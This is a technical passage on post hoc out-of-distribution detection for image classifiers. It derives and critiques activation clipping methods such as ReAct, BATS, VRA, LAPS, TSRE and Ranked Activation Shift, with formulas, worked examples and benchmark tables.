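For ID inputs, the model takes each activation to be a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative draws set to zero as ReLU would do. Since c is positive, the negative draws don't affect the reduction. Writing x − c as (x − μ) − (c − μ) and averaging the two parts separately over the region above c gives

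expected ID reduction = σ · φ(a) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, the limit is one standard deviation above the mean, so a = 1. Since φ(1) is 0.242 and 1 − Φ(1) is 0.159, the reduction is 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159, or about 0.042.

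In the OOD model, each OOD dataset gives every unit its own typical value μᵢ, and the unit's activations vary around that value. Because these typical values are positively skewed on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the combined distribution over all units is positively skewed too. Sun and colleagues approximate it with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, a bell curve whose width is σ(1 + ε) below μ and σ(1 − ε) above it. (This ε is unrelated to the small constant in batch normalisation.) A negative ε makes the upper side wider. With σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, the widths are 0.3 below μ and 0.7 above it, and 70% of the distribution lies above μ.

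If c is at least μ, only the upper side matters. It has the shape of a normal curve whose standard deviation is kσ, where k = 1 − ε, and it carries k times the usual mass. The OOD reduction is thus k times the ID formula with kσ in place of σ:

expected OOD reduction = k²σ · φ(a) − k · (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / (kσ)

Setting ε = 0 makes k equal to 1 and recovers the ID formula. (One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has 1 + ε where it needs 1 − ε, but the formula in the main text is correct.)

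The following values all use μ = 0.5 and c = 1. They separate the effect of skew from that of spread.

| Kind of unit | σ | ε | Share of activations above c | Average excess of those above c | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 | 0 | 15.9% | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| OOD, skewed | 0.5 | −0.4 | 33.3% | 0.41 | 0.137 |
| OOD, more spread out | 1 | 0 | 30.9% | 0.64 | 0.198 |
| OOD, both | 1 | −0.4 | 50.5% | 0.95 | 0.481 |

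Skew alone roughly triples the reduction, because more activations exceed the limit and they exceed it by a larger amount. Doubling the spread has a somewhat larger effect. Together they raise the reduction to more than eleven times the ID value, so under this model we expect a clear gain on networks where OOD activations are both skewed and widely spread. To extend the result from activations to logits, we need a further assumption about the final layer's weights.

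### What the derivation assumes

The positive skew is an empirical observation, and in a network without it, clipping can lower ID activations more than OOD activations. With σ = 0.5 and ε = +0.4, for example, clipping lowers an OOD unit's activation by only about 0.004, a tenth of the reduction for an ID unit.

The model also assumes that all ID units share one mean and one spread, which roughly matches the per-unit plot for ImageNet images. However, the percentile table suggests that the shape is wrong. A normal curve fitted to the table's 65th and 90th percentiles (0.50 and 1.00) would have its 99th percentile at about 1.58, but the measured value is 2.25. About 30% of the curve's draws would be negative and so become zero, but the measured 10th percentile is 0.06. Real ID activations have a long upper tail, so a limit far out in the tail removes more from them than the formula implies.

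Xu and colleagues do find some support for a normal distribution. Their chi-square test on the activations before ReLU gave average p-values of 0.296 for ImageNet images and 0.083 for iNaturalist images. They take values above 0.05 to mean that the assumption is reasonable, though failing to reject normality is weaker than confirming it. The two findings are compatible, because if each image's activations were normal but their spread differed from image to image, pooling many images would still produce a long tail.

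The model also uses the same μ for ID and OOD activations, which is a simplification. In the skewed example with σ = 0.5, clipping lowers the mean activation from 0.54 to 0.50 for ID inputs and from 0.82 to 0.69 for OOD inputs. The mean is higher for OOD inputs both before and after clipping, yet Guglielmo and Masana measured a higher average energy score for ID images on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The higher score for ID inputs must therefore come partly from something the model omits, such as how well their activations align with the weights of one class. Xu and colleagues allow the two means to differ and assume only that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID inputs.

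### Why a larger drop in the mean is not enough

The derivation does not give a good c if we choose the limit that reduces OOD activations the most relative to ID activations. With σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, the difference between the two reductions grows from 0.095 at c = 1 to 0.191 at c = 0.5, but the real ResNet-50's FPR95 rose to 74.62% at c = 0.5. In the model, the difference keeps growing as c falls and peaks at c = 0, where every activation is zero and all inputs have the same score.

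A difference in means doesn't determine how much the two sets of scores overlap, because overlap also depends on their spread and shape. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying all activations by a large factor increases the expected difference between the largest logits of ID and OOD inputs, but doesn't make the two groups any easier to tell apart.

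To address this, they maximised that difference while holding the total amount of scaling fixed. They divided the range of activation values into 100 intervals and found the best multiplier for each, using the ImageNet ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the OOD set. Under ReAct, the multiplier is 1 up to c and then falls off as c/z, so larger activations shrink by a larger factor. The optimised multipliers had a similar shape, although they also reversed the sign of small activations. This supports a ceiling better than the expected-reduction argument does, because the optimisation did not require one. However, ReAct does best on iNaturalist, and the objective was still a difference in means.

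Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare whole distributions of activations rather than their means. They look for the transformation of an activation that makes its ID and OOD distributions as different as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a penalty for retaining information that doesn't help to distinguish ID from OOD. When this penalty is strong, the best transformation levels off at large values, much as ReAct does. When it is weak, the transformation turns downwards, so the largest activations end up smaller than moderately large ones. Mondal and colleagues associate the strong penalty with noisier OOD data, so on their account a flat ceiling is the right choice for some kinds of OOD input and only an approximation for others.

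## Clipping each channel to its usual range: BATS

ReAct's limit of 1.0 suited the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose units have similar means and spreads on ID images. A single limit works less well when units differ. If one unit usually outputs between 0 and 0.2 and another between 1 and 3, a limit of 1 lets the first rise to five times its usual maximum but clips almost everything the second produces. BATS (Batch Normalization Assisted Typical Set Estimation) gives each channel its own upper and lower limits. Zhu and colleagues compute these limits from values that the batch normalisation (BN) layers already store, so setting them requires no images.

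### Typical and extreme features

Zhu and colleagues call the range where most of a channel's training values fell its typical set. They call values inside this range typical features and values outside it extreme features. They hypothesize that a classifier handles extreme features badly because they are rare in training, so training does little to adapt the final layer's weights to them. If so, a score that depends on extreme features is unreliable, and moving each one to the nearest edge of the typical set should make the score more reliable.

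This also applies to ID inputs. A photograph of a familiar object taken from an odd angle may push a few channels out of their usual range, which would make its score less trustworthy.

BATS takes a channel's typical set to be the interval from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the shift and scale learned by BN. Over the training data, the channel's output has a mean of about μ and a standard deviation of about σ, so BATS can find the interval without running many training images through the network and recording each channel's values. BATS uses the same λ for every channel, whereas *Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the interval to the channel.

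If a channel's outputs follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them lie in the interval at λ = 1 and 99.7% at λ = 3. Zhu and colleagues support the assumption of normality with histograms of four randomly chosen ResNet-50 channels, taken before ReLU. The network's last layer has 2,048 channels, so plotting more of them would help anyone using BATS check the assumption.

### The truncated BN unit

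BATS replaces an ordinary BN layer with a truncated one. For an incoming value x, the layer first computes its ordinary output y with the BN formula given earlier, with μ in place of β and σ in place of γ. It then clips y to the interval:

TrBN(x) = min(max(y, μ − λσ), μ + λσ)

The channel from earlier examples has m = 2, √v = 0.5, σ = 1.5 and μ = 1. With λ = 1.25, its interval runs from −0.875 to 2.875. An incoming value of 2.5 gives y = 2.5, which the truncated unit leaves unchanged. An incoming value of 6 gives y = 13, which the unit lowers to 2.875.

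The equation published by Zhu and colleagues uses the incoming value in its conditions, as x − μ ≥ λσ, but the conditions should use the BN output, y − μ ≥ λσ. Code that followed the published equation would leave an incoming value of 2.8 unclipped, because 2.8 − 1 is less than 1.875, and the output would be 3.4, which is above the limit. In a channel with a recorded mean of 10 and the same other values, it would clip nearly every training value to the upper limit. The surrounding text describes bounding "the output features of the BN unit", so the equation almost certainly contains a notation error.

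A learned scale can also be negative, in which case μ − λσ is the larger of the two limits. Using the absolute value of σ avoids this.

The stored values describe the data that the BN layer last used to update them. If someone later fine-tuned the network on other images with its BN layers frozen, μ and σ may no longer match the outputs for the current ID data. One can check this by running a few hundred ID images through the network and comparing each channel's mean and standard deviation with μ and σ.

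### When the lower limit has an effect

In the layer order that Zhu and colleagues describe, ReLU directly follows the truncated BN unit. The lower limit of −0.875 in the example therefore has no effect, because ReLU sets all negative values to zero. The same is true of every channel whose lower limit is zero or less. In these channels, BATS only caps high activations, as ReAct does, but with a separate cap for each channel.

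Narrowing the interval can raise its lower limit above zero, which happens in any channel where μ is greater than λσ. At λ = 0.4, the example channel's interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6, so the channel outputs at least 0.4, even for an image that would otherwise have given zero.

The opposite case is a channel whose upper limit is negative. With μ = −1, σ = 1.5 and λ = 0.4, BATS clips the channel to between −1.6 and −0.4, and ReLU then sets every value to zero. Without clipping, about a quarter of the channel's ID values would be positive and pass through ReLU, so BATS removes whatever they contributed to the logits. Before using a small λ, one line of code can count the channels with μ + λσ ≤ 0, which are the ones it would switch off.

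Guglielmo and Masana note that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer for images, don't apply a ReLU to their penultimate activations. In such networks, the lower limit clips every unusually negative value, which ReAct's upper limit would leave unchanged. Neither network has BN layers to supply the limits, so a BATS-style clip has to estimate each unit's mean and spread from training images.

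### Shortcut connections and average pooling

A ResNet performs two operations that the order BN, ReLU, final layer leaves out. The last block of a ResNet-50 adds a copy of its input (the shortcut) to the output of its final BN layer, then applies ReLU to the sum. Average pooling then reduces each channel's 7 × 7 grid of values to its mean. Zhu and colleagues say only that they clip the penultimate layer, and don't describe how they handle the shortcut or the pooling. Alibaba's EasyRobust toolkit lists the BATS code among its OOD detection examples, so anyone reproducing the ResNet figures can check the placement there.

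The placement matters because the BN interval describes only the BN output. If the truncated unit lowers a value to 2.875 and the shortcut then adds 4, the activation is 6.875, far above the channel's upper limit. A negative lower limit can also change the activation. A BN output of −2 with a shortcut of 3 gives an activation of 1, but clipping the −2 to −0.875 first raises the activation to 2.125. Clipping the sum instead would enforce the limits, but they describe only one of its two parts.

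The BATS experiments also use DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and WideResNet-28-10. These networks have no shortcut after their last BN layer, which feeds the activation function directly, so the published description applies to them unchanged.

ReAct clips the pooled vector, which *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes as the usual starting point for post hoc methods. BATS's truncated BN units clip each position in the grid before pooling, so the two methods can treat the same channel differently. With a ReAct limit of 1 and a BATS limit of 2.875, consider a channel with 49 positions. If one position has a value of 20 and the rest are zero, the pooled activation is 0.41. ReAct leaves it unchanged, while BATS reduces it to 0.06. If all 49 positions have a value of 2, the pooled activation is 2, which ReAct halves and BATS leaves unchanged.

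The BN interval is also too wide after pooling, because an average varies less than the values in it. The average of 49 independent values would have a seventh of their standard deviation. Neighbouring positions are correlated, so the real reduction is smaller, but λ still needs separate tuning for each placement.

Later papers sometimes place the clip differently. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) defines BATS as a clip on the feature itself, where μ and σ are that feature's mean and standard deviation over the training set. Its reruns of BATS also gave weaker ImageNet results than the original paper reports. Readers comparing BATS results across papers need to check what each paper clipped.

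### How the interval width trades variance against bias

Narrowing the interval makes a channel's output vary less but also moves its mean. Zhu and colleagues calculate both effects for ID inputs, assuming the BN output y is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The variance calculation adds two contributions. Values inside the interval keep their distance from the mean, and clipped values all end up exactly λσ away from it. Dividing the total by the original variance σ² gives the share that remains:

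C(λ) = [2Φ(λ) − 1 − 2λφ(λ)] + 2λ²(1 − Φ(λ))

φ and Φ mean the same as in the ReAct derivation. The bracketed term comes from the values inside the interval, and the last term comes from the clipped values. C(λ) is 0 at λ = 0, where every output equals μ, and approaches 1 as the interval widens.

The calculation of the mean has to include ReLU. Suppose the upper limit is positive and the lower limit is zero or less. Clipping then changes ReLU's output only when y exceeds μ + λσ, and it removes exactly the excess. The average excess is the expected ID reduction from the ReAct derivation, with λ in place of a, so the mean changes by

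bias = σ(λ − λΦ(λ) − φ(λ))

which is never positive. For the example channel with λ = 1.25, the variance before ReLU falls from 2.25 to 1.49, and the mean after ReLU falls by 0.08.

The paper also presents a second form of the bias as equivalent, but this form is missing a factor of 1/√(2π). At λ = 1.25 it gives −0.326σ, more than six times the correct −0.051σ. The proof in the appendix by Zhu and colleagues ends with the incorrect form, so code for choosing λ should use the formula above.

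When the lower limit is positive, the formula overstates the shift because raising low values to that limit offsets part of the loss. For the example channel at λ = 0.4, the formula gives a shift of −0.230σ, but the actual shift is −0.151σ. When the upper limit is negative, the channel loses its whole mean.

Lower variance can help because the detection threshold is usually set at the score that 95% of ID inputs exceed. If a few extreme activations spread the ID scores out, the threshold is low and many OOD inputs exceed it. In the experiment by Guglielmo and Masana described earlier, which lowered activations by a different method, the mean ID score dropped by 1, but the scores also became less spread out. If the scores were normally distributed, the threshold would have risen from 9.96 to 10.75. The mean OOD score also fell, so more OOD inputs would have been below the threshold.

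A narrow interval also erases differences between inputs, as a low ReAct limit does, and the variance formula doesn't account for this loss. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with histograms of ImageNet and Textures scores at λ = 0.7, 0.85, 1.25 and 3, and report that a very small λ worsens detection. The two formulas can't be used to find the best intermediate λ, because neither includes OOD inputs or specifies how much bias to accept for a given reduction in variance.

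### The widths used in the experiments

Zhu and colleagues set λ separately for each network and training set, then used the same value for all OOD sets. The table lists their values and what the normal model implies for each. The last column assumes that the upper limit is positive and the lower limit is zero or negative.

| λ | Network and ID data | ID values outside the interval | Share of variance left, C(λ) | Shift in mean |
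|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 68.9% | 0.126 | −0.230σ |
| 0.7 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 0.316 | −0.143σ |
| 1.0 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 31.7% | 0.516 | −0.083σ |
| 1.25 | ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 21.1% | 0.662 | −0.051σ |
| 1.5 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 13.4% | 0.778 | −0.029σ |
| 3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 0.995 | −0.0004σ |

The largest width λ is 7.5 times the smallest, and even for two networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images the widths were 0.7 and 3, so BATS has no default comparable to ReAct's 90th percentile. Once λ is set, BATS can compute its limits from the network without data, but choosing λ requires images. The appendix lists the values but does not explain how to find them. A reasonable approach is to try widths from about 0.4 to 3 on held-out OOD images and, when two widths perform similarly, to prefer the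 wider one, because widening the interval brings the score closer to the unclipped score.

With a range as narrow as λ = 0.4, BATS treats more than two thirds of a channel's ID values as extreme. The final layer constantly received such values in training, so it is hard to attribute MobileNet-v2's improvement to removing rare, poorly modelled ones.

For the ResNet-50, the appendix gives λ = 1.25 for the main ImageNet results and λ = 1 for the last block in a comparison of layers, yet the two sets of figures are identical on every OOD set. One of the values is presumably a misprint, so a reproduction should try both.

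### Results with the energy score

Each figure below is an average over four OOD sets. For ImageNet these are the usual four, and for CIFAR they are SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, resized LSUN scenes and Textures. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

| Network and ID data | FPR95 (%), unclipped / ReAct / BATS | AUROC (%), unclipped / ReAct / BATS |
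|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.16 / 32.22 / 27.11 | 85.82 / 92.95 / 94.28 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 50.85 / 35.45 / 29.54 | 87.10 / 91.88 / 93.20 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 60.00 / 46.70 / 41.09 | 85.46 / 88.05 / 90.39 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37.01 / 33.84 / 29.96 | 93.53 / 94.29 / 94.84 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 40.95 / 36.15 / 33.26 | 91.15 / 92.40 / 93.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.20 / 58.12 / 52.73 | 83.92 / 89.04 / 90.42 |
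| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 67.58 / 65.02 / 62.60 | 82.51 / 85.25 / 86.48 |

BATS had the lowest average FPR95 of the three on every network, 2.4 to 5.9 points below ReAct's. Most of the improvement over the unclipped score was already achieved by ReAct. On the ResNet-50, ReAct lowered the average by 25.9 points, and BATS lowered it by a further 5.1.

BATS's improvement over ReAct varied across datasets. With a ResNet-50, switching from ReAct to BATS lowered FPR95 from 51.31% to 38.90% on Textures and from 17.77% to 12.57% on iNaturalist, but only from 34.64% to 34.34% on Places. Textures accounts for about 60% of the drop in average FPR95. With DenseNet-121, the largest gain was on SUN, where FPR95 fell from 40.41% to 30.45%. The results therefore don't identify one kind of OOD image that BATS handles better than ReAct.

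Zhu and colleagues also tested KNN, which does no clipping and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. KNN did far better than BATS even on Textures, where KNN's FPR95 was 11.77%, but much worse on the other three sets.

A harder test used ImageNet-O, whose images come from outside the ImageNet classes and are especially difficult for classifiers. The ResNet-50's AUROC was 48.55% with the unclipped energy score, slightly worse than chance. ReAct raised it to 56.68% and BATS to 64.48%. BATS was the best of the five methods compared, but it still ranked more than a third of ID and OOD pairs in the wrong order.

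Zhu and colleagues mainly used the energy score, but BATS also improved the softmax score, ODIN and a gradient-based score.

### The substitution of softplus for ReLU

One detail in the appendix affects how the ImageNet results compare with those from other papers. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in all their ImageNet models, on the grounds that it gives more robust features. Softplus is a smooth curve close to ReLU:

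softplus(y) = log(1 + exp(35y)) / 35

The two functions differ most at y = 0, where softplus gives 0.02 and ReLU gives 0. That difference is small for one unit, but softplus replaces ReLU throughout a deep network trained with ReLU, and small changes can accumulate from layer to layer.

The unclipped ResNet-50 results suggest that they did. The average FPR95 of 58.16% is close to the 58.41% in the ReAct paper, but the results on individual sets differ more. On iNaturalist, FPR95 was 46.65%, compared with 55.72% in the ReAct paper, and on the other three sets it was two to three points higher. The change of activation function may explain these differences, although other aspects of the set-up could contribute.

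The comparison within the table is still fair in this respect because, according to the appendix, all the ImageNet models use the substitution. But the table doesn't show how much BATS would improve detection on an unmodified ReLU network. Anyone adding BATS to one should measure the unclipped score and ReAct again on that network instead of mixing figures from the two papers.

### Effects on classification and on earlier layers

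Zhu and colleagues report that BATS slightly improves classification accuracy. With λ = 3, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.548% to 74.610%, which is 31 more correct answers on 50,000 images. DenseNet-121's rose from 71.956% to 72.050%. Both networks also improved slightly on each of five kinds of corrupted image, including blurred and noisy ones.

These figures fit the hypothesis that extreme values contribute little to classification, but the detector uses λ = 1.25 on the same two networks. In the normal model, that clips about 21% of ID values, compared with 0.3% at λ = 3, so the figures are weak evidence of the network's accuracy at the detector's setting. As with ReAct, taking the predicted label from an unclipped pass prevents clipping from affecting accuracy.

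Clipping early layers did less harm with BATS than with ReAct. Clipping only the first, second or third block of the ResNet-50 gave average FPR95s of 59.08%, 57.62% and 53.84%, respectively, compared with 58.16% without clipping. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 5 for the first two blocks and λ = 2 for the third to protect the layers that follow. Clipping at five standard deviations changes almost nothing, so these results do not show that early layers tolerate clipping.

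Clipping all four blocks gave the best result, 26.12%, but that was only a point better than clipping the last block alone, and Zhu and colleagues kept the simpler version.

### The loss on Tiny ImageNet

ReAct hurt detection on Tiny ImageNet more than BATS did. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's FPR95 rose from 15.18% without clipping to 17.75% with BATS and 22.80% with ReAct. The CIFAR-100 ResNet-18's FPR95 rose from 40.12% to 44.41% with BATS and 45.62% with ReAct. On the other three OOD sets, BATS improved detection for both networks.

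Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the bias that clipping introduces. Widening the interval to λ = 8 undid the loss, but they kept λ = 3 in their main results because a deployed detector can't adjust its limits to an OOD set it hasn't seen.

This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the BATS formula predicts a bias of only 0.0004σ at λ = 3, where only about one ID value in 370 lies outside the interval. Widening the interval to λ = 8 should therefore leave ID scores almost unchanged, but FPR95 changed by 2.65 points.

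The gains on the other sets are also hard to explain. Under the normal model, clipping at λ = 3 should reduce variance by only 0.5%, but FPR95 dropped from 54.03% to 38.42% on SVHN and from 55.30% to 43.81% on Textures, so something else must be responsible. The ID values may have much longer tails than a normal curve, or OOD images may exceed the limits far more often than ID images do. Because this network is a ResNet, the clip may also act on a sum that includes the shortcut, which could greatly change the share of clipped values.

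Gao and colleagues dispute the assumption that activations are normally distributed. They plotted activations that deviated strongly from a normal curve, and they measure each channel's skewness to correct for it. But they work with the features that enter the final layer, which are bound to be lopsided because ReLU has usually removed the negative half of the distribution. The histograms that support BATS show values before ReLU, so both findings can be right, and which one matters for a detector depends on where it clips.

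### Two explanations for the benefit of clipping

BATS and ReAct both clip activations, but their papers explain the benefit differently. According to the ReAct paper, OOD inputs cause unusually high activations, so an upper limit lowers their scores more than it lowers ID scores. According to the BATS paper, extreme activations make scores erratic for every kind of input, and limiting them narrows the range of ID scores, which allows a better threshold.

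The per-unit plots of WideResNet-28-10 described earlier suggest that ReAct's premise does not hold in general. To support their own account, Zhu and colleagues plotted four scores for ImageNet and SUN images and found that BATS reduced the variance of each.

At λ = 3, however, the large gains on SVHN and Textures are easier to explain by ReAct's account, in which the OOD inputs are the ones that exceed the limits. In the normal model, a clip this wide has almost no effect on ID variance. The MobileNet-v2 setting of λ = 0.4 fits neither account well, because it changes most ID values, not mainly rare extremes or OOD peaks.

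BATS's better results do not show whether its rationale or ReAct's is right, because the two methods also differ in other ways. BATS sets separate limits for each channel, sometimes has an effective lower limit, and may act before pooling. Zhu and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so any of them could explain the advantage.

A practitioner can measure both effects in a particular network by recording, for each set of images, what share of BN outputs fall outside the interval and how far outside it they fall on average, then comparing the standard deviation of the ID scores before and after clipping. If the outputs for OOD images exceed the limits by much more than those for ID images, the ReAct account fits that network. If the excess is similar but clipping narrows the spread of ID scores, the BATS account fits better, and the gain is less likely to depend on which OOD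 images the system receives.

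## Other ways to reshape activations, and when to prefer them

ReAct and BATS leave activations within a range unchanged and set those outside it to the nearest limit. Later methods apply a different function at the same point, between the penultimate and final layers. Some of these functions also lower small activations, some rescale the whole vector, and one keeps only the activations' ranking by size.

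### VRA: lowering small activations as well as large ones

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, derived the best function for someone who knows how both ID and OOD activations are distributed. They wanted to widen the gap between the mean ID activation and the mean OOD activation while changing ID activations as little as possible. For an activation z, they looked for the function g that minimises

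E_ID[(g(z) − z)²] − 2ρ · (E_ID[g(z)] − E_OOD[g(z)])

E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD activations, and ρ sets the weight of the gap. Since g can take any value at each z, the expression can be minimised one z at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g(z) = z + ρ · (1 − p_OOD(z) / p_ID(z))

where p_ID(z) and p_OOD(z) measure how common the value z is among ID and OOD activations. If a value is half as common among OOD activations, g raises it by 0.5ρ. If it is three times as common among them, g lowers it by 2ρ.

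Xu, Lian and colleagues estimated both densities from histograms, with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist, SUN and Places as OOD data. The resulting function lowered very high and very low activations and raised those in between. A deployed detector has no access to p_OOD, so VRA imitates this shape with two limits:

VRA(z) = 0 if z < α; z if α ≤ z ≤ β; β if z > β

The limits α and β are percentiles of the ID activations, such as the 60th and 95th. VRA with α = 0 is the same as ReAct. A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to every activation between the limits. With β = 1.5 and a constant of 0.3, an activation of 1.4 becomes 1.7 and an activation of 3 becomes 1.5. The largest activations end up below moderately large ones, as in one of the solutions that Mondal and colleagues derived.

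The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the ImageNet ResNet-50 with the energy score.

| OOD set | ReAct | VRA | VRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38 | 15.70 | 15.48 |
| SUN | 24.20 | 26.94 | 23.50 |
| Places | 33.85 | 37.85 | 34.62 |
| Textures | 47.30 | 21.47 | 19.66 |
| Average | 31.43 | 25.49 | 23.31 |

Most of the improvement comes from Textures, and plain VRA is worse than ReAct on both scene collections. VRA is therefore most useful when the expected OOD inputs resemble the texture images that ReAct misses. The gain was larger on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 was 65.86% with ReAct, 47.12% with VRA and 43.34% with VRA+.

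Xu, Lian and colleagues also tested the exact function g, using histograms of all the ID and OOD images. Average FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 3.50%, or to 13.09% when the histograms came from a random 1% of the images. A deployed detector can't use histograms of all the images, but the 1% result suggests that fitting g to a small sample of the expected OOD inputs may work better than using any fixed shape. However, a function fitted to one kind of OOD input may fail on another.

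### LAPS and TSRE: adapting the interval to each channel

BATS allows every channel the same number of standard deviations. In LAPS, He and colleagues adjust this number according to how the channel compares with the rest of the layer:

upper limit = μᵢ + σᵢ · [λ + m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ)]

lower limit = μᵢ − σᵢ · [λ − m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ)]

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of channel i over the training images, and μ̄ and σ̄ are their averages over all channels. The settings m and n control the strength of the adjustment. When both are zero, LAPS uses the same interval as BATS.

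Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tuned LAPS for the ImageNet ResNet-50 and chose λ = 2, m = 0.6 and n = 1. Suppose μ̄ and σ̄ are both 0.5. A weakly active channel with a mean and standard deviation of 0.3 has an upper limit of 0.9 without LAPS's adjustment and 1.00 with it. For a more active channel with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the adjustment lowers the limit from 2.60 to 2.08. LAPS thus moves the channels' limits closer together, making it a compromise between BATS's per-channel limits and ReAct's single limit.

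The adjustment depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations were ten times as large, μ̄ − μᵢ and σ̄ − σᵢ would be too, and the same m and n would change the intervals ten times as much. m and n must therefore be tuned for each network. Kim and colleagues tried 108 combinations for LAPS and three percentiles for ReAct.

*ITP* (2024) criticizes LAPS for estimating one range per channel from all classes together. If a channel is strongly active for zebras and almost inactive for everything else, the pooled range describes neither group well. ITP instead computes each weight's contribution to a class's logit (the weight times the activation) and drops the weight for the current input if that contribution is far above its usual range.

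Gao and colleagues built TSRE on the same kind of interval as LAPS and added three properties of each channel. Discriminability describes how much the channel's average activation differs between classes, and activity is the size of that average. Both change the interval's width:

λₖ = λ + ω · Dₖ · (μ̄ − μₖ + σ̄ − σₖ) + Aₖ

Dₖ is lower for more discriminative channels, and Aₖ is the channel's activity, set to zero for channels below a chosen percentile. TSRE also subtracts a third property, the skewness of the channel's class averages, from both limits, which lowers the interval for channels with a long upper tail.

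An ablation on MobileNet-v2 trained on ImageNet shows what each addition contributes. FPR95 is the average over the four usual OOD sets.

| Version | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Energy score, unclipped | 62.39 |
| LAPS | 34.99 |
| TSRE without discriminability | 33.76 |
| TSRE without skewness | 32.35 |
| TSRE without activity | 29.01 |
| TSRE | 27.60 |

Discriminability matters most, since without it TSRE loses 6.16 of the 7.39 points it gains over LAPS. On the ResNet-50, TSRE improved on LAPS by only 2.83 points, from 23.68% to 20.85%.

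Several details make TSRE harder to reproduce. The published discriminability formula includes the cosine similarity between the class averages of a single channel. That similarity is always 1 for two positive numbers, so the term carries no information after ReLU. Skewness has no units, so a skewness of 1 lowers both limits by 1 whether the channel's activations are typically 0.5 or 50. Gao and colleagues report their best results at ω = 21, θ = 1 and p = 5%, but they do not define θ in their method section. Unlike the other clipping methods, TSRE also needs class labels for the training images.

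Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) question whether a detector needs every channel. In *Discriminability-Driven Channel Selection for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they select channels instead of correcting all of them. TSRE's discriminability measure comes from this paper.

### Ranked Activation Shift: keeping only the order

Guglielmo and Masana's Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) replaces every activation with a value from the sorted ID profile described earlier. For a new input, the unit with the largest activation receives the first value in the profile, the unit with the second largest receives the second, and so on.

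Suppose a layer has five units and the ID profile is 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. The table shows what RAS, two partial versions of it, and ReAct each do to one input.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rank | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| RAS | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Downward shifts only | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
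| Upward shifts only | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| ReAct with c = 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

After RAS, every input has the same five values, and inputs differ only in which unit has which value. Doubling all of an input's activations would leave its score unchanged. A high score now requires the most active units to have large weights for the same class. Activations of exactly zero tie in rank, so code should break ties the same way every time.

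RAS has no settings to tune, but on the four ResNets in the OpenOOD benchmark it had a lower average FPR95 than ReAct at its best setting. The difference was 1.5 points for ImageNet, 2.6 for CIFAR-100, 5.4 for ImageNet-200 and 11.0 for CIFAR-10. RAS barely affected classification accuracy, which fell from 76.17% to 76.04% for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

### What RAS implies for ReAct's explanation

Guglielmo and Masana ran the two partial versions to find out which direction of change helps. The full results cover both directions on all four networks, including the downward result for ImageNet given earlier. The AUROC columns give the change in percentage points from the unmodified energy score, averaged over the OOD sets. The last two columns compare the energy scores before and after full RAS.

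| Network and ID data | AUROC, downward only | AUROC, upward only | AUROC, full RAS | Gap between ID and OOD means | ID standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 | 4.85 → 4.39 | 4.38 → 3.12 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 | 5.48 → 3.61 | 4.57 → 1.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 | 3.54 → 2.15 | 3.75 → 1.84 |
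| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 | 3.13 → 2.01 | 1.51 → 0.84 |

Both directions improved the average AUROC on every network. The gap between the mean scores shrank each time, so the improvement came from narrower distributions.

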